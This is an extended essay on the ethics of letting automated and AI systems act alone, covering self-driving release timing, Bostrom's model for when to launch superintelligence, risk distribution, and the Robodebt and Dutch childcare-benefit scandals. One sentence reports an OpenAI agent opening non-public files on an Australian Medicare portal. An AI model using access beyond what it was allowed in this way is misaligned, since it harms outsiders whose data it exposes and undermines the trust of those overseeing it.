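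So accountability is a good reason to name a person who is responsible for letting the system act and can stop it. That person doesn't have to make each decision. The argument is stronger for lethal force, where the law punishes individuals and often requires proof of intent. If a normally reliable autonomous weapon attacks a school, the commander who launched it may have committed no crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for such a death, and that using the weapons would therefore be wrong. Nobody may be guilty when a soldier makes an honest mistake either, but the soldier can at least be tried to find out whether the mistake was honest.

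Someone who is refused a benefit needs to know why in order to challenge the refusal. A low error rate across 100,000 claims doesn't show whether their own claim was decided correctly. If anything, good software makes explanations more important for the 2,000 people whose claims it gets wrong, because officials will be inclined to assume it was right.

This argument holds, but it supports a right to reasons and an appeal, and doesn't settle who should decide first. Officials don't always explain their decisions accurately either. If software can give the true grounds for a refusal and a person hears the appeal, there is little reason to have an official make the first decision. Explanations matter less where nobody has a decision to contest. For example, pedestrians want a self-driving car to brake, and only investigators need to know why it didn't. Britain's draft principles for self-driving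 cars leave explainability to other parts of the regulations.

The argument from dignity is that certain decisions about a person should be made by someone who can understand what is at stake for them. On this view, a machine that jails or kills people treats them as items to be processed, even if it is never wrong, so lowering its error rate doesn't answer the objection.

Concern for dignity can still be outweighed. Those 3,000 claimants might prefer a correct decision from a computer to a wrong one from a sympathetic official, and it would be odd to refuse them in the name of their own dignity. Letting each claimant choose would respect both preferences, and Article 22 partly does this by allowing consent. Civilians in a war have no such choice. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because robots needn't act out of fear or revenge.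 A ban would need the dignity argument only if he is right, and in that case it would lead to more civilian deaths. It also isn't obvious that being killed by a bomb from a distant aircraft is more dignified than being killed by a robot.

The test also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an error. People agree that a missed tumour is an error, and they mostly agree about errors in benefit claims with clear rules, but they disagree about whether a prisoner deserves mercy or whether destroying a bridge is worth the deaths of the civilians on it. An "error rate" for mercy could only measure how often software disagrees with past judges, who disagreed with one another. Neither the claim that software errs less than people nor the break-even calculation then has a clear meaning. This is a better reason to reserve such decisions for people than any of the three above, but it covers far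 fewer decisions than the law now reserves for them.

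## Counting the cost of waiting

Keeping a safer system out of use also harms people. Supporters of early release argue:

1. The present way of doing things kills or injures people every year.
2. The system would kill or injure fewer.
3. So each year of delay costs lives.

The deaths caused by delay are hard to see because nobody can tell which crash victims would have lived if regulators had allowed safer cars on the road sooner. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, investigators can name the victim and look for the fault. Regulators can expect blame for the pedestrian's death and very little for the deaths caused by delay, which gives them a reason to wait too long.

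*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) says that perhaps the strongest argument against research on the ethics of self-driving cars is that it might delay the release of cars that could save lives. The paper answers that saving the most lives isn't the only moral standard, and that the safety benefits were still speculative.

### Kalra and Groves on near-perfect cars

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compares rules for when Americans may buy self-driving cars. A permissive rule allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver, while stricter rules require them to be 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves estimated road deaths under these rules in 500 scenarios that differ in how fast people switch to the cars and how fast the cars improve. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the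 scenarios in detail.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when sales start | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Across all 500 scenarios, the permissive rule nearly always saved more lives in the short term and always did in the long term.

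Very few of the extra lives come from replacing human drivers with imperfect cars. A simple calculation comes close to both totals in the table if the cars' share of miles rises in a straight line, early cars improve steadily until 2035, and about 54,000 people a year would die without the cars. On these assumptions, early release saves only about 77,000 of its 1.1 million lives before 2035. The rest are saved later, when the cars are nearly perfect and many more people already use them than if sales had started in 2040.

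The result therefore depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how people adopt the cars. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user supplies the figures for adoption and improvement, and the model calculates the deaths from them. So "always" means in every combination that Kalra and Groves tried. Another input is whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought. If they can't, early buyers may spend a decade in a car that is only 10% safer.

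(RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the work.)

The report's recommendation is more cautious than its title. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the report suggests that a "middle ground" between 10% safer and nearly perfect may save the most lives. The main reason is public reaction, which the death estimates don't include.

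### If early failures lead to a ban

Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year. A system 10% safer than human drivers, used everywhere, would prevent 4,000 of those deaths. A version 50% safer than human drivers, ready in three years, would prevent 20,000 a year. A regulator can allow the first version now and replace it later, or wait for the second. The cars are the same after year three in both cases, so waiting would result in 3 × 4,000 = 12,000 more deaths.

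Now suppose that early failures turn the public against the cars, and the government halts all use just as the better version arrives. Each year of the halt costs 20,000 lives, so the gain from early release is gone after 0.6 years, or about seven months. If the chance of a halt is only 20%, the halt would have to last three years to cancel the gain. In general, early release is better on average if

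*qh* < 0.6,

where *q* is the probability that early release causes a halt and *h* is the length of the halt in years. Groves told Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that if the public was unprepared for deaths, the technology might be put "on ice for 20 years". A halt that long would need only a 3% chance to cancel the gain.

In this formula, *q* is the *extra* chance of a halt from releasing early. The better version would still leave 20,000 deaths a year. If everyone used self-driving cars, nearly all of those deaths would happen in them, and that might provoke a halt too. Waiting lowers the chance of a halt only if people would forgive the better version more readily.

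### What happened after Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's safety operator had been looking at her phone. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber stopped its test cars everywhere. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh nine months later and agreed to sell its self-driving division in 2020.

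In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024.

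Both companies eventually left the business, but neither crash stopped the industry. Waymo launched a paid taxi service near Phoenix in the same state and year as the Tempe crash, and it kept driving in San Francisco after Cruise's suspension. By early 2026 its taxis were open to the public in 10 American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026).

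So a shocking crash can end a company's programme without leading to a general ban, but two crashes can't establish much more than that. Nobody had shown that Uber's cars were safer than human drivers, so we can infer little from the reaction to Herzberg's death about how people would treat a system with a good record. California's complaint about Cruise was partly about the company's honesty, so it is hard to know how long a suspension would have lasted if Cruise had immediately told regulators everything. Both fleets were also small, whereas a system used everywhere that was 10% safer than people would be involved in thousands of deaths a year. There is no precedent for how the public would respond to that.

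### How quickly people switch

The example also had everyone switch to the new cars on the first day. Suppose instead that the cars' share of miles rises by two percentage points a year until it reaches 80%, after 40 years. Early release then saves about 360 lives in the first three years, not 12,000.

If waiting delays the start of the same 40-year process by three years, however, about 46,600 more people die. For decades, humans still drive six percent of miles that the safer cars would have driven.

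The result can reverse if people adopt the safer version faster. If that version took 34 years instead of 40 to reach 80% of miles, waiting would cause almost no extra deaths. If it took 30 years, as in RAND's waiting scenario, waiting three years would save about 33,000 lives. Waiting doesn't save lives in RAND's scenario because the cars arrive 20 years late, and adopting them ten years faster can't make up for that. The argument against waiting is therefore much stronger for a long wait for a nearly perfect product than for a short wait for a much better one.

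### Does early use improve the system?

*The Enemy of Good* concedes that few lives might be lost by waiting if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but considers this implausible. Waymo's record since then suggests that it was more plausible than it seemed. Its cars reached an 82% reduction in injury crashes after 271 million driverless miles, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. That figure covers injuries rather than deaths, and only on the roads Waymo chose. The cars also needed much practice on public roads, though they did not need millions of customers first.

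RAND suggested in 2016 that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall if using them brought better cars sooner. In its example, a system 10% more dangerous than people would cause 4,000 more deaths a year. If using it brought forward a version 50% safer than people by a year, that would save 20,000 lives, so the dangerous system could be in use for almost five years before it did more harm than good. But the people killed in those years would have been safer without it, and any benefit would go to others.

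How much a system learns from use depends on whether anyone discovers its errors. A car crash is obvious, but errors by X-ray software may go unnoticed once radiologists stop reading the images. Giving that software more autonomy could therefore slow its improvement. A hospital that wants the software to improve quickly would do better to use it widely while radiologists still check its work.

### What waiting can teach

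The second premise, that the system would harm fewer people, is usually a forecast. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) assumes that a self-driving car should be safer than a human driver, and asks how anyone could decide whether it is before the cars are in use. Test mileage cannot show whether the cars would cause fewer deaths, so a regulator who releases them early is betting that they would.

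Waiting can improve the odds of a good outcome if somebody uses the time to gather evidence. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a health service is considering an AI system that decides which emergency callers get an ambulance first. The system has an 80% chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 20% chance of causing 200 extra deaths a year. A one-year test without real patients would reveal which. The table gives the expected number of lives saved over ten years, based on these invented figures.

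| Policy | Calculation | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and never go back | 10 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200) | 400 |
| Test for a year, then start only if it works | 0.8 × 9 × 100 | 720 |
| Start now, but stop after a year if it fails | 0.8 × 10 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 | 760 |

If the health service can't go back because it has dismissed its call handlers, waiting a year is better than starting now by 320 lives. If it can go back, starting now is better by 40 lives, provided that a year of use reveals a failure as reliably as the test. The argument against waiting is therefore strongest when a decision is easy to reverse. It is also strong when waiting produces no evidence, for example when an application sits unread in an office.

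In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays the argument that nobody cuts short a cancer drug trial because people are dying of cancer in the meantime. He finds both sides of the debate compelling. The comparison is a good answer to the view that present deaths alone justify release, because many promising drugs fail their trials. It is less persuasive once there is good evidence, since researchers do stop a drug trial early when the results are so favourable that it would be wrong to keep the drug from the other patients.

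### Other ways to save the same lives

The first premise describes the present, but roads could become safer even if the system is not released. RAND's *The Road to Zero* describes a possible 2050 in which American roads have many self-driving cars, but also ordinary cars that brake automatically, streets designed to slow traffic, and better trauma care. If these other measures alone would cut deaths among human drivers by 15%, from 40,000 to 34,000, a self-driving system that led to 36,000 deaths would no longer look like an improvement.

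That comparison only works if the country has to choose. A city can narrow its streets and also allow self-driving taxis, and slower traffic would probably make both self-driving and human-driven cars safer. The other measures become an alternative when they compete for the same money, or when people neglect them because they expect self-driving cars soon. A hospital with a backlog of X-rays, for instance, should compare autonomous software with hiring another radiologist, if one is available.

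### Bostrom on superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies the argument from delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Some researchers think that building it could kill everyone, and want to stop or pause the attempt. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people already die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and that a superintelligence might find cures for both.

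Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, where critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill them anyway, and a successful operation would give them many more years. They may be better off waiting for a more skilful surgeon, as long as they don't wait too long.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

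(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

This figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If success brought only 20 extra years, the highest tolerable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Discounting the future also lowers the tolerable risk. Bostrom's middle discount rate is 3% a year, which means a year of life counts 3% less for each year one has to wait for it. In the choice between now and never, that rate reduces the tolerable risk from 97% to about 44%.

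### Launching later

Bostrom's later models allow the launch to be delayed while researchers make the AI safer. In the first of these, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p* and falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in that risk is larger than the chance of dying in the meantime, after allowing for the chance that the launch would have failed anyway. The best time to launch is

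*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. Here are some results.

| Initial risk of killing everyone | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
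| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Launching immediately can be the better choice when progress in reducing the risk is slow, because waiting achieves little, while fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon done. The remaining risk can still be enormous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who waits nine years launches with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

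Discounting the future lengthens the best delay before launch, because the centuries to be gained count for less. Assuming that life after launch would be twice as good shortens the delay. Bostrom also accounts for most people valuing ten extra years more in a short life than in a very long one, which also favors waiting. These changes usually don't lead to a delay of many decades, but a large fall in ordinary death rates could, because fewer people would die while waiting for safer AI.

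He then divides the wait into the time before anyone can build such a system and a pause between building and launching it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years. One version adds safety tests, so the launch date depends on the results. Waiting again has option value, but the tests he assumes are weak. They can identify terrible systems but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk of killing everyone from a 20% risk.

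Bostrom says that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". He counts only the interests of people alive today, leaving those of future generations for later work. He also treats the launch date as one person's choice, but real attempts to pause might push development into secret or military projects, or turn a short pause into a permanent ban.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

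In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects most strongly to leaving out future generations. If everyone dies, nobody will be born afterwards, and Bostrom himself became well known for arguing that this would be the worst part of such a disaster. Other critics add that the assumption practically guarantees the conclusion, because if only living people count and only AI can save them from old age, almost any gamble on AI will look good.

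Bostrom has replied that he does not endorse this moral view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future.

That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but even modest concern for future people changes the answer greatly. Suppose people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait then grows from about 9 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to 6%.

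Häggström's second objection is that the paper measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom does consider people who care about others. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. As Häggström notes, this covers only people who are already alive. It also leaves out anyone who doesn't want to live for centuries or would hate to see the world change that much.

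The surgery analogy is weakest on consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, and a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be in serious trouble even if the odds were excellent. A company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, many of them young and healthy. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes instead that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

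Using averages causes another problem. In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, compared with 40 without the launch, so launching would be the better choice under the simplest model. Almost nobody would accept such a launch, and a limit on catastrophic risk would rule it out whatever the average.

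Critics also say that Bostrom neglects other ways to live longer, just as the argument for self-driving cars can neglect safer streets. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. Bostrom agrees that such progress would be a good reason to delay the launch, and one of his models assumes that death rates fall sharply beforehand. But he treats this as a special case and never estimates how likely it is, although it could affect how long it is best to wait.

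Häggström finally accuses Bostrom of encouraging readers to favour speed while including disclaimers that let him deny having recommended it. Bostrom answers that the paper states its limits openly, beginning with the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". It does, but its conclusion still calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, although the models support that analogy only for people who don't care about anyone not yet born.

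## When the people who gain are not the people harmed

A heart patient who agrees to an operation makes the decision, runs the risk and gets the benefit. When an organisation lets an AI system act alone, these roles often fall to different people. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins by sorting everyone concerned into decision-makers, beneficiaries and people exposed to the risk, though one person can have several roles. Hansson and Hélène Hermansson introduced this *three-party model* in 2007, with examples from railways and a list of questions, including whether the people exposed to the risk also benefit from it, whether they have any say, and whether the decision-maker profits from risks that other people run.

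| System | Who decides | Who benefits | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | The company and its regulator | The company, its passengers, and anyone a human driver would have hit | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers |
| Benefits-fraud detector | Ministers and the benefits agency | Taxpayers | Claimants |
| Software that clears X-rays alone | The hospital | The hospital, and patients who get their reports sooner | Patients whose illness the software misses |

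*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) combines this model with the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's list of ways the roles can be divided. In one example, an AI system designs attachments for surgical robots. The developer controls the risk, while the patient both bears it and benefits, which Wolff calls a *paternalistic* relationship. When an agency uses a fraud detector, the relationship is an *externality*, because the agency makes the decision and keeps the savings while claimants suffer from the errors. Externalities are usually more worrying, because a developer whose tools injure patients will lose customers, whereas an agency may save more money by making more errors in its own favour.

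Morris, Maddalon and Miner describe the same problem in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, using a term from insurance. *Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the losses. The owner of an autonomous system has this incentive if others bear all the losses from its failures. They add that people near the machine may come to trust it too much. A pedestrian who has seen a hundred robotaxis stop may step out in front of the next one without looking.

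The person exposed may also be a complete outsider, as when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal in 2026.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't take these roles into account. A policy is acceptable if everyone's gains add up to more than everyone's losses. The usual justification is a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes the *Kaldor–Hicks test* if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never actually pay them.

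Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraud detector saves a benefits agency $20 million a year. Half of this is the pay of staff who used to check cases. The other half is money that the software wrongly withholds from 2,000 people, at $5,000 each. The net gain is

$20 million − 2,000 × $5,000 = $10 million,

so the detector passes. The agency could refund all 2,000 people and still be $10 million better off.

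If the agency quickly refunded the people it harmed, few would object. But it would first have to find out which decisions were wrong, and it saved money by dismissing the staff who could do that.

Defenders of the test reply that governments adopt thousands of policies, so someone who loses from one will gain from another, and the tax and benefits system can help anyone who keeps losing. This argument is reasonable for a new road but works badly for the fraud detector, because claimants may face one compliance check after another and would have to rely for help on the same system that took their money.

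### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

A dollar matters more to someone living on benefits than to an average taxpayer. If it matters five times as much, the result becomes

$20 million − 5 × $10 million = −$30 million.

The number five is a *distributional weight*. In this example any weight above two turns the gain into a loss.

Economists usually calculate weights from income:

weight = (average income / person's income)^η,

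where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone on half the average income has a weight of two. Researchers estimate η from the risks people take with money, from how satisfied people on different incomes are with their lives, and from how steeply governments tax the rich. With η at 1.3, a weight of five applies to people on about 29% of the average income. The fraud detector would do more harm than good if the people it wrongly cut off had less than about 59%.

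The British Treasury's guide to appraising public projects allows analysts to use weights, with η at 1.3, alongside the unweighted figures. American practice has changed twice in three years. In 2023 the White House revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations, to allow weights with η at 1.4. The Trump administration revoked the revision in 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses. (Using the same VSL for rich and poor already works like a weight, since it values a poor person's safety at more than that person would pay.)

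Critics say that weights can justify waste. With a weight of five, a programme that costs taxpayers $4 million and gives poor people $1 million worth of help would pass, although sending them the $4 million would help four times as much. This is a strong objection to using weights to choose spending programmes, but a much weaker one to using them for the fraud detector, because the alternative there is to leave poor people's money alone.

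Weights also don't account for the 2,000 people's legal right to the money they lost. If the agency saved $60 million instead of $20 million, the detector would pass again even with a weight of five, and those people would still have lost that money.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was something like this example on a far larger scale. It compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the official inquiry's overview. The welfare department had made such comparisons for years, but its staff examined only the 20,000 or so most suspicious cases each year, and asked employers for details before raising a debt. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, in most cases with no official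 involved. The government expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The main fault was in the calculation. A person's benefit depended on their income each fortnight, but employers often reported one total for a much longer period. If the recipient didn't explain the discrepancy, the system spread that total evenly over the period.

A hypothetical student earns A$1,300 in each of ten fortnights and nothing in the other 16 fortnights of the year. She claims benefits only in those 16 fortnights, so she owes nothing. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$500 in all 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the department appears to have overpaid her by A$200 in each of the 16 fortnights. It bills her for A$3,200 and may add a 10% penalty.

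She could clear herself with payslips from up to five years earlier, but the department had told people on its website to keep them for only six months. It also left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate inquiry report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the royal commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, and the commissioner was confident that there had been other such tragedies.

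Robodebt cost more than it saved. The commission estimated that running the scheme and winding it back cost A$971 million, according to the transcript of the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Savings offset about A$406 million of this, leaving a net cost of A$565 million. The scheme therefore failed an ordinary cost-benefit test, even without extra weight for the losses of poor people.

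### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later how much they were entitled to. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The country's data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held dual-nationality records on about 1.4 million people. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

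A parliamentary committee had already reported on the scandal in *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020. Officials had treated whole groups of parents as fraudsters without individual evidence, and parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the entire benefit. In a hypothetical case, a mother who received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share would have to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

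The government resigned in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each family it had wronged. With an early estimate of 26,000 families, that came to at least €780 million, and later counts were higher.

### Was it the computer?

Most of the damage in both countries came from policies that officials could have applied with pen and paper.

| | Failures of policy | Failures of automation |
|---|---|---|
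| Robodebt | Averaging income; making people disprove a debt; adding penalties without evidence; ignoring legal advice | Deleting records of declared income; counting earnings twice when employers' names did not match; using screens that nobody had tested with recipients |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Demanding full repayment for small mistakes; treating groups of parents as fraudsters | Using citizenship in risk scores; giving officials no reason for a high score |

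The student would have received a bill for A$3,200 even if the Australian software had worked perfectly. In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

Removing the staff was a failure of both kinds, because ministers and officials wanted the savings and only a computer could have handled so many cases without staff. The old reviews would probably have found the student's payslips, because an official would have asked her employer for them.

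Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as the lawyer Raymond Sun points out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. He sums up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The Dutch case suggests that human review is not enough. Officials there examined the applications the model selected, but they knew only that the score was high, and the rules they applied turned small gaps in paperwork into huge debts. Review protects people only if the reviewer can find out what happened and has the authority to correct it.

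### Fair beforehand or fair afterwards?

Neither scheme is fair by any reasonable test. It is harder to judge a system that reduces total harm but shifts some of it onto other people.

One approach comes from *contractualism*, a moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed. It holds that an action is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk:

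- On the *ex ante* view, imposing a risk is fair if everyone's prospects improve beforehand.
- On the *ex post* view, it is fair only if whoever is in fact harmed could not reasonably object.

The hypothetical fraud detector fails even the ex ante test. Suppose it checks 200,000 claimants in a country with 20 million taxpayers. Each claimant has a 1% chance of losing $5,000, an expected loss of $50, while each taxpayer gains $1.

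The discussion of Britain's rule against disproportionately increasing any group's risk used an invented car fleet that cuts road deaths from 1,600 to 800 a year but raises cyclist deaths from 80 to 90. Suppose the country has 60 million people, 2 million of whom cycle, and all other road deaths are spread evenly over the population. The table gives each person's approximate risk.

| Person | Yearly deaths per million before | After |
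|---|---|---|
| Never cycles | 25 | 12 |
| Cycles, and also walks or travels by car | 65 | 57 |
| Travels only by bicycle | 40 | 45 |

Most cyclists also walk or travel by car, so their overall risk falls, and on the ex ante view they have no complaint. Someone who goes everywhere by bicycle faces an added risk of 5 in a million. On the strict version of the view, the fleet is unfair until the company deals with this, perhaps by making the cars slow down near cyclists. A looser version would compare her complaint with other people's. Banning the fleet would increase a non-cyclist's risk by more than 13 in a million, so the company could go ahead.

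On the ex post view, the cyclists who actually die have a strong complaint against the fleet, even though their chances were good beforehand. But the fleet saves roughly 810 other people a year, and each of them could object just as strongly to a ban. Many contractualists side with the larger group when complaints are equally serious, so the fleet may be permissible on the ex post view as well.

The two views give different answers when the benefit to each person is small. Suppose driving faster would save 21 million passengers three minutes each but kill one of them. Every passenger might accept a 1-in-21-million risk of death to arrive three minutes earlier, so the speed could be fair ex ante. Ex post, the dead passenger's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about a slower journey.

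Critics of the ex post view say it would forbid too much, since almost every useful activity eventually kills someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for moral rights. If everyone had a right not to have their risk of death increased at all, nobody could drive in a town where other people live. The encyclopedia suggests treating risk as a fair exchange, in which people may endanger others by driving because others may do the same to them, though someone who only cycles gains little from that exchange.

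The ex ante view is open to a different kind of abuse, because a person's "prospects" depend on how much detail we use to describe that person. X-ray software might improve the prospects of the average patient while missing more illness among patients from ethnic minorities. An organisation can make almost any system look fair by averaging over enough people, so it should use everything it knows, or could easily find out, about who is at greater risk.

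The ex ante view explains why concentrating risk seems wrong. The encyclopedia compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The first option causes fewer deaths on average, 0.9 compared with 1, but most people would choose the second. Hansson similarly recommends weighing each person's risk against that person's benefits.

The ex ante test seems better for deciding whether to release a system, because the other test forbids nearly everything and so doesn't help with the decision. But a victim still has a claim to help afterwards, even if the odds were good beforehand.

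### Making the winners pay

Under *strict liability*, a company must pay for the harm its system causes even if nobody was negligent. This makes the payment in the Kaldor–Hicks test real, and it also changes the company's own calculation. The break-even error rate was *c*/(*rL*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *r* the share of errors it catches and *L* the loss from an error. A company that pays only a share *k* of the losses will use

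*c* / (*rkL*)

instead. If only one victim in ten ever receives compensation, *k* is 0.1, and the company will tolerate ten times as many errors before it pays for review.

Strict liability cannot compensate the dead, and it does not help the injured if the company is bankrupt. Compulsory insurance solves the bankruptcy problem. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when a car causes an accident while driving itself, but London's robotaxis probably fall outside it because they have safety drivers. An injured cyclist might have to sue the safety driver for negligence, the developer for defective software, or both. Anthony Gold notes that such a claim may require the car's sensor recordings and software logs.

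The cyclist may therefore have an easier claim against a driverless taxi. Mondaq's *The UK's automated vehicles (AV) regime is moving into its next phase* (2026) reports that the government aims to have all its rules in place in the second half of 2027, and that insurers' access to vehicle data remains a major issue. Parliament could close the gap by making the insurer pay whenever software was driving, supervised or not. After paying the cyclist, the insurer could argue with the developer about who was at fault.

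A compensation fund suits harms that are numerous or hard to trace to one company. The United States pays for rare vaccine injuries from a small tax on each dose, and a levy on each robotaxi trip could work the same way. Compensation is much slower when a scheme is set up only after the harm. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a court approved A$475 million in extra compensation in June 2026, on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022. The earlier sum averaged less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people the Australian government had pursued. Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive money from the new settlement. Those who ask for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the online system began. Administration may cost up to another A$60 million.

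### Counting errors by group and consulting the people exposed

If an organisation publishes only an overall error rate, it can't compensate a group for extra errors or stop making them. But figures for a single group can be hard to interpret. A rise in cyclist deaths from 80 to 90 could easily be chance, since a count of that size typically varies by about nine from year to year. A regulator would need several years of data on deaths, or data on injuries, which are much more common, to know whether the fleet caused the rise.

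Which error rate the organisation reports also matters. Suppose a fraud detector catches 80% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The first group contains 100 fraudsters and the second contains 10.

| | Fraudsters flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Second group | 8 | about 50 | 86% |

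An honest person has the same chance of being flagged in either group. But an official who assumes that a flag means fraud will be wrong far more often about the second group, so the agency should publish both figures. Calculating them may require data on nationality or ethnicity, which the Dutch tax authority misused. A national statistics office could hold those data separately and give the agency only the totals.

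The people exposed to a risk could also have a say before the system starts. They can't each have a veto, because then any one resident could stop everyone else in town from driving, but they can be consulted. The designers of Robodebt consulted no outside group with an interest in welfare. Any such group could have told them that the earnings of students and casual workers vary from fortnight to fortnight.

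The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the government consult welfare organisations before it changes the benefits system, and that the department listen to its frontline staff. It also calls for a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and for published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. These measures would have made the income averaging much harder to hide.

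But consultation may achieve little when the agency badly wants the savings. The Australian government had already received written legal advice against averaging and went ahead anyway. The commission also recommends that the government consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, but the recommendation does not include a power to stop them.

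## Errors that repeat, spread or end in catastrophe

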